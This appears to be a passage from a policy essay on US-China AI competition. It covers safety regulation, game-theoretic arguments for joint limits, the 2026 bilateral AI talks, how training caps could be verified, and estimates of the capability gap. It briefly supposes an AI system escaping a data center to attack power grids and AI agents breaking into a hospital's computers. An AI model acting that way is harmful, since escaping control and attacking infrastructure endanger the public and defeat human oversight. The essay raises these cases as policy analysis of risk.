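A small lead might not help the armed forces much. Graylin writes that it can take over 12 months to certify a model for the Pentagon's most sensitive work, and cites reports that American planners used a 20-month-old Claude model for recent operations in Iran. If those reports are right, China could match a new American model before the American military was allowed to use it. The Pentagon could fix this by certifying models faster, which has little to do with how strictly Congress regulates AI developers.

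In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, mainly asks whether dropping safety rules would make a country more secure, as supporters of the policy claim, rather than whether "race" is the right metaphor. He calls the policy the "Regulation Sacrifice" and identifies three assumptions behind it: that speed produces a durable lead, that rules slow innovation considerably, and that racing without rules improves national security overall.

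Abiri tests the claim about security over three periods and argues that in each, a country that removes its safeguards becomes easier to hurt. In the near term, he fears cyberattacks and mass-produced misinformation, which adversaries would find easier without disclosure rules, liability or checks on where content comes from. In the medium term, AI could help small groups make biological weapons that only state laboratories could once make. In the long term, countries rushing to be first would deploy AGI they couldn't control.

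But his argument about durable leads also counts against purely American rules. Abiri says the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. If capabilities spread that quickly, a terrorist refused help by an American model could soon ask a Chinese one. Rules on American models would then give only a few months of protection, unless China adopted similar rules. Some of the safeguards he defends avoid this problem, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, which can catch a dangerous sequence whichever model helped design it. Abiri also writes that, in the long term, deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable AGI, but he shows at most that it makes this more likely.

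Chatham House (2023) warns that governments in a race may sidestep their ethical principles or keep them only to get ahead. Schumer came close to the latter when he defended safety rules for the sake of innovation.

The race framing can also hide policy work that doesn't fit it. In *Beyond the AI arms race*, Turobov (2026) reports an analysis of 1,041 policy documents from international bodies such as the United Nations, NATO and the African Union. He expected the contest between America and China to have split them into camps, but found that they had similar aims, including accountable algorithms and data protection. However, such general aims are easy to agree on, and none of these bodies builds frontier models. Their agreement is useful for ordinary AI policy but offers little guidance on how to stop an American or Chinese company from losing control of a system.

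### Rivalry and Chinese military aims

Most of these critics accept that the rivalry is real. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke call competition between the two countries inevitable for now, and Turobov says it would be naive to dismiss it. CNAS's *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (2018) called the term "arms race" too narrow but said there was "clearly" military competition. Part of the dispute is therefore about wording, and resolving it wouldn't settle whether a particular safety rule is wise.

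In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) give the hawkish reply that the competition comes from politics, because the United States and China want fundamentally different world orders and each sees AI as a source of power to shape one. They say China is building up its military and technology for purposes that include invading Taiwan. This is a good answer to the claim that the two countries have different goals in AI, because China could use ordinary AI to aim missiles, find submarines or break into American networks even if it had no interest in AGI.

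Some critics of the race framing understate Chinese AI's ties to the military. Triolo writes that the companies developing China's most advanced models have "little or no links to China's military". The Pentagon disagrees, at least about Alibaba and Tencent, which it lists as Chinese military companies. The listing is a rival government's accusation and doesn't prove much alone. But Graylin, who is sympathetic to Triolo's view, concedes that the Chinese state can direct its companies when it sees a critical national interest. As early as 2018, an article in The Conversation said that Beijing was pursuing military AI to exploit weaknesses in American forces.

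A lack of military ties is also less reassuring when a developer publishes its models. Like anyone else, the Chinese army can download an open-weight model and adapt it without asking its developer. The American army can do the same, and both armies can also use open-weight models from American companies this way.

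## The case for limits agreed with China

People who want to agree on limits with China can accept most of what the hawks say about the rivalry. The two governments may well want different world orders, and China's army may use AI against American forces. But if a developer loses control of a very powerful AI system, the damage could spread to other countries. A system that escaped from a data center in Texas could attack power grids in Shanghai as easily as in Houston.

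The argument for joint limits has four steps:

1. Nobody yet knows how to keep control of AI far more capable than humans.
2. Losing control of it would harm both countries, so neither gains by building it first.
3. Neither country can remove the danger by stopping alone, because the other could still build it.
4. Both should therefore agree to limits that bind them both.

The third step is also part of the case for speed. Vance asked what China would do if America paused, and concluded that America shouldn't. Supporters of joint limits think the same question is a reason to get China to pause too.

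The second step is the most doubtful, because it holds only for loss of control. A country that kept control of its AI might gain a great deal by being first. Still, the two countries share some interests in preventing misuse. A text from CISS, a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gives the example of biological weapons made with AI's help, which would benefit neither country. It also warns that either government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for a deliberate attack. These are good reasons to talk and share safeguards, but they don't by themselves show that anyone should slow down.

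### Four kinds of limit

"Limits" can mean anything from a halt to a telephone line, and different people ask for each.

- A mutual pause by treaty would stop both countries from training more powerful models until it was safe to continue. The campaign group PauseAI wants one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, published a draft agreement in 2025 that would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.
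- A ban on superintelligence would leave today's models alone and forbid AI far more capable than humans. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) asks for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and the public supports it.
- A negotiated pace would let development continue, but more slowly. Amodei's September essay proposes this as its last step. An open letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, had already used the phrase as its title.
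- Confidence-building measures wouldn't limit development at all. Governments would warn each other about accidents and compare methods of testing, so that neither misreads the other. Bessent supports these, and so do MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

An enforceable ban on superintelligence would amount to a pause above some threshold. Nobody can measure how close a model is to superintelligence, so the ban would have to restrict something measurable, such as computing power.

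A pause also isn't a joint limit unless China observes it. In November 2026 Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, said Congress must "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Congress can bind companies that operate in America, but it can't stop a Chinese laboratory that doesn't operate there. Vance's objection is strongest against a pause like Ansari's if there is no agreement with Beijing.

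### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether an agreement could last depends on which outcome each country prefers most, as two simple games show. In both tables, the first number is America's ranking of the outcome and the second is China's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
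| **America restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **America races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, America gets a payoff of 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, America gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for America either way, and China is in the same position, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3. Promises don't help, because each side does better by breaking them.

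The stag hunt takes its name from a story in Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Here each side most wants both to hold back:

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **America races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this second game, America does better to restrain itself if China does, and to race if China races. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable outcomes, and which one results depends on trust. The researchers Babic and Wong argue that the United States and China are in this game, because each would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to restrain itself too.

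The amount of trust required can be large. Suppose that the numbers measure how good each outcome is, and that America thinks China will restrain itself with probability *p*. Restraint is then the better choice when

4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) > 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above one half. If being left behind is a disaster, worth −5 instead of 1, *p* has to be above seven eighths. People who think a Chinese victory would be terrible can therefore agree that this is a stag hunt and still want to race.

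The games differ in how a country compares racing alone with mutual restraint. Suppose that racing alone would bring America a benefit *V* if it kept control of its AI and a harm *H* if it didn't, that the chance of losing control is *q*, and that mutual restraint is worth *R*. America prefers mutual restraint when

*R* > (1 − *q*)*V* − *qH*, or *q* > (*V* − *R*) / (*V* + *H*).

If winning is worth 10, restraint 5 and a catastrophe −90, then trying to win and restraint have equal expected value when the chance of losing control is 5 percent. If a catastrophe is worth only −10, they are equal at 25 percent. So someone who thinks the danger is small will see a prisoner's dilemma where someone more worried sees a stag hunt, even if they agree about everything else.

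Babic and Wong may be right about what is good for the two countries, but governments act on what their leaders believe, and Trump told Douthat that the risk was "not nearly as real" as people claimed. Mutual restraint also requires both leaders to prefer it. If Xi saw a stag hunt and Trump saw a prisoner's dilemma, Trump would race whatever Xi did, and Xi's best reply would be to race too. Comparing test results and accident reports might bring their estimates of the danger closer together, which is one reason to value talks even if they produce no limits.

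### From Geneva to the Washington summit

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. MacCarthy and Schonander write that the meeting stalled and want future delegations to pair senior officials with technical experts.

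Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima that November, when they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts. The commitment was narrow and had no inspections, and it probably prevented neither side from doing anything it wanted to do.

The present talks stem from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, when he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI. A Chinese spokesman said the two countries had to promote AI's development and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

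The first round of AI talks took place in September as part of trade negotiations, China's commerce ministry said (Yicai, *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下 双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led it, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. MacCarthy and Schonander had advised keeping export controls out of the AI talks. That is harder when the same officials are also negotiating over trade, and a dispute about chips could more easily interrupt the work on safety.

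Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and the White House and the Chinese State Council published what they had agreed in almost the same words. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements side by side. The two countries would hold a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. These are the best documented of the 2026 commitments, because each government confirmed them in its own statement.

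Even so, the accounts differ on what to call the technology. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". The quoted passage of the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. A Chinese spokesperson said only that Beijing respected the American wording, according to Al Bayan's *واشنطن وبكين تتعاونان لمعالجة الحوادث المتعلقة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*. The name hardly matters, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with American claims about what Xi has accepted when the Chinese haven't confirmed them.

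If agents built by an American company broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing would have to work out whether Washington had ordered the attack, and a prompt warning through the channel might prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it wasn't clear which incidents would justify using the channel. By 17 November the governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

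Washington, for its part, can't warn Beijing about an accident it hasn't heard about, and no federal law yet requires every frontier developer to report one. The 72-hour rule in the FRONTIER Act would help, so at least one domestic safety rule would make an agreement with China work better.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next talks to compare how they test advanced models before releasing them and how they keep people in charge of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, as ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race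 with China* (2026) points out.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. That passage doesn't mention weapons or the armed forces.

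The report of a military understanding comes from Bessent, who described it on CNBC the next day. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks mentioned it. Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reported in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous* (2026). So two American officials have described some kind of agreement, and the published Chinese account is compatible with their descriptions but much vaguer.

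Bessent's description is also ambiguous. He said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI shouldn't be autonomous for "major military actions". The first standard would cover a ship's defenses firing at an incoming missile, while the second might cover only the start of a large attack. The first would be hard to reconcile with the Autonomous Warfare Command that Hegseth announced on 30 September. Neither government has explained what the understanding requires or how anyone would monitor it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

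An officer who has ten seconds to approve a strike could also satisfy a rule about human involvement without exercising much judgment. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to decide faster than its enemies. He thinks commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under wartime pressure, unless there are clear limits on which decisions humans must make.

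The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, UDN reported, but neither government seems to have announced results by early December. A separate memorandum on preventing military accidents was unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

None of these talks has limited the development of AI. Bessent told CNBC that keeping humans in charge of major operations had "nothing to do with competition", and he was mostly right, because neither country has to delay a model to keep that promise. Such promises are therefore easier to make, but they are weak evidence that either government would accept a limit that required a sacrifice.

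### Whether China would refuse

The main objection to joint limits is that China would reject them, or accept them and cheat. So far, rejection has been the more common problem. When Amodei proposed slowing down, a Chinese state newspaper rejected the idea as an attempt to hold back China's AI. In September, China also didn't sign the call by more than 20 countries for binding safety measures.

Beijing has an obvious reason to object, since America would keep its lead if both countries slowed down equally. American chip controls make the offer look worse. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department issued its rule on rented chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, says America isn't "pursuing the strangulation of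 China", but Chinese officials could reasonably want more assurance than his statement.

After the Washington summit, however, Trump told reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because America was so far ahead, Al Bayan reported. This is poor evidence of a Chinese offer, since he said both that they had talked about AI at length and that they hadn't spent much time on it. But like Beijing, he suspects that a slowdown would mainly hurt his own side.

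A serious offer would therefore have to include something for China, which is behind. The United States could relax some chip controls in return for Chinese limits and inspections. Trump has already suggested that he might allow sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, HeadTopics reports, apparently without asking for such limits. Supporters of export controls would object that the chips would shorten America's lead, and they'd be right unless the inspections worked.

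China's refusal of a proposal from an American company doesn't show how it would answer a proposal like this from the American government. The American government is also an obstacle. Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown and told the United Nations that he opposed any international scheme to control AI.

### What inspectors could check

If China did agree, the two countries would need a way to catch cheating. Very large training runs are the easiest thing to find. An H100, an Nvidia chip widely used since 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 3 × 10²¹ over 90 days at 40 percent efficiency. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act, would take about 32,000 of these chips in that time. With cooling and other equipment, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellites can detect the buildings and their cooling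 systems, and inspectors could check the power supply.

Chips are also fairly easy to count when they're new, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones. Governments could record each chip at the factory and later have inspectors check that it is still where its owner says it is.

The same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions, so inspectors who find a data center still can't tell what its chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally store a fingerprint of the model it is working on. The owner would keep a record of the training run. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips, then rerun small parts of the recorded training to check whether it produces those fingerprints. This could expose a false declaration without inspectors watching the whole run, but both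 countries would have to trust the chips' security and find a way to protect company secrets.

Old and smuggled chips are a harder problem. The Supermicro case involves servers worth $2.5 billion that prosecutors say went to China. At roughly $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that is over 60,000 chips, nearly twice as many as the large training run would need. A register started today would miss any existing chips that their owners chose to hide. It would also miss chips made by Huawei unless Beijing let inspectors into the factories.

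Lower thresholds are harder to enforce. A run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days, which would fit in an ordinary commercial building. That is why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. The threshold would also have to keep falling as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in three years.

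Some things would be almost impossible to verify. Inspectors couldn't see a researcher's new idea for a training method, or easily find someone adapting an open-weight model on a few machines. They also couldn't confirm that a human controlled a weapon, because an army could demonstrate one version of the software and use another in war. The promise that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen is therefore much harder to check than a limit on large training runs would be. As far as anyone has reported, they haven't discussed such a limit.

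Governments have dealt with this kind of problem before by restricting only what they could verify. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections. A cap on the largest training runs would be a similar compromise. It would slow the most expensive projects but not restrict smaller ones, including some dangerous ones.

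Such a cap could work even if inspectors were sometimes slow to find a violation. If they took three months to discover a secret training run, and America resumed its own work as soon as they did, China would gain roughly three months. With a six-month lead, America would still be ahead. China has no lead to protect it against American cheating, so it would have more reason to demand quick and intrusive inspections of American companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit outside evaluators, but neither has offered to admit any chosen by Beijing.

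## How far ahead the United States is, and what China is pursuing

A six-month lead, like the one in that example, is close to most estimates for 2026, but those estimates only compare AI models' test scores. The United States is much further ahead in computing power, while China is strong in cheap models that people around the world use. Outsiders can't easily tell who leads in military AI.

### Model capability

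The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's testing body, gives the most detailed account of how it estimated the gap. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated so far, on nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks) covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

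To get that figure, CAISI treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability *θ*, each task has a difficulty *δ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI fits this formula to the results of 35 models and gives each model one overall score. An extra 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. CAISI then looks for an older American model at about DeepSeek's level. That was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

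The result depends heavily on the tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, the same model matched American models that were only two months old. It also did about as well as the leaders in mathematics, but those tests are now so easy that they barely separate the best models. On a private CAISI test, which asks models to rewrite programs in another language, it scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure to DeepSeek's. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* cautions that the agency probably has a political agenda.

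The gap looked smaller by summer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks it matched an American model released four months earlier, in February 2026.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, estimated in July that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed American ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The institute tested skills such as finding security flaws and carrying out cyberattacks, as Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in* explains, so the estimate doesn't cover science or ordinary programming. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* nevertheless reported it as a finding about AI in general.

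Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, compares very differently with American models depending on the test. It beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding on Arena, a site where users vote on which model's work they prefer. Axios responded with the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reported much weaker results on a hacking test, in which models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. The strongest American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 on average, and Kimi K3 never did.

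The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 fell from third in the world on an index of model intelligence in July to ninth by mid-September, after American companies had released newer models.

Estimates of the gap may disagree partly because they were made on different dates. Suppose each new Chinese model is five months behind when it comes out, and the next one arrives four months later. The measured gap will grow from five months to nine and then drop back to five, even if neither country is gaining on the other. An analyst would see China falling behind just before a release and catching up right after it.

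The latest estimate, from November, puts the gap at six to seven months. The research institute Epoch AI reached it by comparing Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Ahmed also reports Mozilla's estimate of three to six months for open-weight models. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a range of three to twelve months. Graylin, who opposes broad export controls, wrote in spring that the gap had narrowed to two or three months.

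| Who and when | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, on five kinds of task | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, overall | About 6 months, by release dates |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models, cyber tasks only | About 4 months, by release dates |
| UK AISI, July 2026, in NDTV | Chinese open-weight models with closed frontier models, cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
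| Epoch AI, November 2026, in Ahmed | GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, a separate estimate | Open models with closed ones, from any country | About 4 months |
| Mozilla, November 2026, in Ahmed | Open-weight models with the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| CNAS, 2026 | Advanced Chinese and American AI | 3 to 12 months |
| Graylin, spring 2026 | Frontier models, citing "recent market data" | 2 to 3 months |
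| David Sacks, June 2026, in Moriarty | He gave no basis for the figure | 6 to 9 months |

Most overall comparisons based on published tests put the United States six to eight months ahead of China. Sacks's figure fits that range reasonably well, but Graylin's estimate and Trump's claim in November that China was a year behind do not.

Other analysts give the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a 6 percent difference in performance in June, down from 9 percent in May. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. Converting these percentages into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. A 6 percent gap is six months if the best score rises by 1 percent a month, but two months if it rises by 3 percent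 a month. The percentage gap also shrinks when both countries' models approach full marks on an old test.

It isn't clear whether the gap is growing. The Decoder reported that CAISI's data showed it widening up to May, while an independent index showed it holding roughly steady. The British institute found it narrowing in cyber tasks. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University told The Korea Times that the gap was "narrow and fragile". The estimates for 2026 give little reason to count on it staying the same.

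### Open models and Chinese models

Several of these estimates compare open models with closed ones, but people often repeat them as if they compared China with America. The two comparisons give similar numbers because the strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. However, the gap between open and closed models can change without any change in what Chinese developers are able to build. It would vanish if OpenAI published its best model's parameters, and it would widen if Chinese companies kept their best models private.

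The divide between closed American models and open Chinese ones already has exceptions. Meta, Nvidia and the start-up Thinking Machines publish open-weight models in the United States, and ByteDance's Doubao, one of China's most popular chatbots, is closed.

The right comparison depends on the threat. Open models from any country matter for the threat from criminals, who can strip out the safeguards. The best Chinese model of any kind, including unreleased ones, is the relevant one for the threat from China's government. The lead in public releases can be longer or shorter than the real one, because companies in either country may withhold a stronger model from the public for months. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026.

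### Computing power

All the estimates put the United States far ahead in compute. 80,000 Hours writes that it has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, while Matt Sheehan estimates about ten times as much. Anthropic cites a study that gives a ratio of about 11 to one, but only if Washington tightens its controls. The study's ratio for the present must then be below 11, and so even further from 80,000 Hours' figure of 16.

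These ratios are only a rough check on Anthropic's claim that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Four percent is a ratio of 25 to one, much higher than the others, but it compares one year's production by two companies, while the others compare all the computing power available in each country. China also has other chipmakers and a stock of Nvidia chips, some of them smuggled. Nvidia sells to the whole world, and Google and Amazon make their own chips. China could therefore have a tenth of America's computing power even if Huawei's share of production is tiny.

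The Huawei estimate also comes from the two companies' roadmaps, which are plans, and Anthropic cites it in a paper that argues for tighter controls. Checking it would require a separate count of the chips Huawei makes. For now, the claim that China has at least several times less compute has much better support than the exact figure of 4 percent. The drop to 2 percent could happen even if Huawei made more chips. If Nvidia's output quadrupled and Huawei's doubled, for example, Huawei's share would halve.

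The compute gap is surprisingly large compared with the gap in test scores. By the earlier conversion of compute into time, a 16-fold advantage equals a lead of between about 14 months and two and a half years, depending on how fast developers' compute is growing. Yet Chinese models trail by six or seven months in test scores.

Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers copy American methods, and ChinaTalk adds that they can buy similar training data more cheaply. In the United States, several rival developers also split the available chips and use many of them to serve customers, so only part of the country's total compute goes into its best model.

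### Adoption and military use

Chinese models have spread quickly because they are cheap and open. In October 2026 the three models that handled the most text on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. CNAS found that Chinese models there cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. List prices don't always reflect the cost of a task, though, because some models use more text to finish it. When CAISI compared the full cost of tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro was up to 53 percent cheaper than a similar American model on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41 percent more expensive on the other two.

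OpenRouter is also a poor sample of worldwide AI use, because many companies buy directly from OpenAI and Anthropic. Although China leads on some measures of how much developers use open models, America leads by a lot in revenue. 80,000 Hours reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 percent of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance's chatbot has about 380 million users a month, and ChatGPT has more than twice as many every week.

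Neither measure shows which economy gets more out of AI. Graylin points to Chinese factories, which install 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots, and to China's growing supply of electricity. Both would help China use AI in manufacturing, but a robot that only repeats one weld doesn't need an advanced model. Qian warns against mistaking a country's resources for useful capabilities.

China's military use of AI is harder to judge. CNAS concludes that the best Chinese models are good enough for intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that energy needs and slow response times have kept the army from using them widely. Anthropic writes that the army is already buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks. Both can be true, because an army can buy a system well before it relies on it in a war.

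Graylin thinks China might adopt new models faster, since its agencies face fewer testing delays than the Pentagon. But faster adoption wouldn't necessarily make China stronger, because quick approval can also put an unreliable system into service.

### What China is pursuing

Chinese government documents on AI are mostly about using it. The State Council's AI+ initiative of August 2025 calls for adoption of AI devices and agents to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It covers areas such as science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The Communist Party's proposals for the five-year plan that began in 2026 repeat the initiative and call for China to lead in industrial uses of AI.

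Company leaders describe bigger aims. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in interviews before the company became famous that its goal was AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told a conference that AGI was only a starting point and superintelligence was the final goal. These statements may be sincere, but they also help to attract researchers and investors, as similar statements do in California. Z.ai's investors, for example, are paying for its ambitions. According to CAISI, the company had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of $65 billion, about 600 times as much, in July 2026.

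Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, offers a way to reconcile the two. An AI expert from a leading Chinese university, he reports, said that the big Chinese companies do pursue AGI, but that the idea drives neither Party policy nor the many local governments and businesses investing in AI. Most companies need products that earn money soon. This is one unnamed person's account, given at a dialogue meant to improve relations, but it fits the published plans and agrees with Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke.

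*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) similarly concludes that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". But a government that has companies capable of building frontier models could change its priorities much faster than one starting from nothing.

Anthropic reads the same policies differently. It says the Communist Party is highly motivated to make China the leading AI power and has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips. It sees the AI+ initiative, which promotes AI adoption, as part of China's effort to win the contest.

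The official texts don't settle the dispute. In April 2023, about two weeks after Schumer announced his plan, the Politburo called for attention to *tongyong rengong zhineng*. English translators render the term as either "artificial general intelligence", which suggests an attempt to match the human mind, or "general-purpose AI", which could describe any chatbot.

Beijing's reluctance to buy H200 chips is more informative. If it expected AGI to decide the balance of power within a year or two, it would probably have taken every chip it could get. But if it is preparing for a long rivalry, it might well accept slower progress now to depend less on America later. Its reluctance is therefore strong evidence that China is not sprinting to AGI, but hardly any evidence that it doesn't want to be the leading AI power.

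People who study China disagree more about how long its present policy will last than about what that policy is. Graylin describes fiercely competing companies that Beijing does not direct from day to day, but notes that the state has recently pushed some of them to adapt their models to Chinese chips. American politicians could easily misjudge what China wants now and still be right to prepare for a change.

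### What a few months are worth

A six-month lead would matter most if AI greatly sped up its own development. Rendall and colleagues quote a forecast by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that continued scaling would probably bring "a century's worth of technological progress in a decade". At that rate, six months would bring as much progress as five years at today's pace. Even if China went through the same acceleration only six months later, the United States might have weapons and defenses during that half year that China couldn't match.

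There is some evidence that this has begun. OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese developers say their own models are speeding up their research, according to The Decoder. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, points out that the length of the software tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every four months. At that rate, if China is six and a half months behind, American models can handle tasks about three times as long as Chinese models can. If the length doubled every two months, the same lead would let American models handle tasks about nine times as long.

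Anthropic makes a stronger claim, that an advantage in compute "compounds" as better models help to design the next ones. If that were already happening on a large scale, the American lead should also be growing when measured in months. The measurements don't clearly show this. CAISI found a gap of about eight months in May, and Epoch found six to seven in November. This is a reason to doubt that the lead is already compounding, though it may still do so later.

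A temporary advantage would also have to be large enough to use. Rendall and colleagues discuss the fear that a superintelligence could make nuclear deterrence useless by finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers or by building a missile defense with no gaps. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could defeat even methods devised by a superintelligence, and others who think spies would soon copy whatever gave the leader its edge. Graylin adds that America would have to attack with an untested system before its advantage disappeared, and that China's response would be devastating. A lead of a few months could therefore be decisive only if AI progress accelerates sharply, the leader can turn its models into weapons almost at once, and its rival can neither copy nor withstand them.

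If most of the value comes from adoption, a six-month lead matters much less. A hospital or a factory may take years to change how it works, and will often use a model more than six months old. Cursor, an American company that sells a coding tool, built its own model on a Chinese open-weight one even though stronger American models existed. Daniel Remler of CNAS worries that countries that build their systems on Chinese models will find them hard to replace. He warns in ПРАЙМ's *Китай обгоняет США в гонке ИИ за счет дешевых моделей, пишет Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian summary of a Bloomberg article, that America might then keep the best technology but lose influence over much of the world.

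Customers still pay heavily for the strongest models, as the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic shows. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has written that he keeps wanting his models to be cheaper and faster, but that being smarter still seems to matter most. A lead of several months has so far been worth a lot of money to American companies, but it's much harder to show that it has given the United States power over China.

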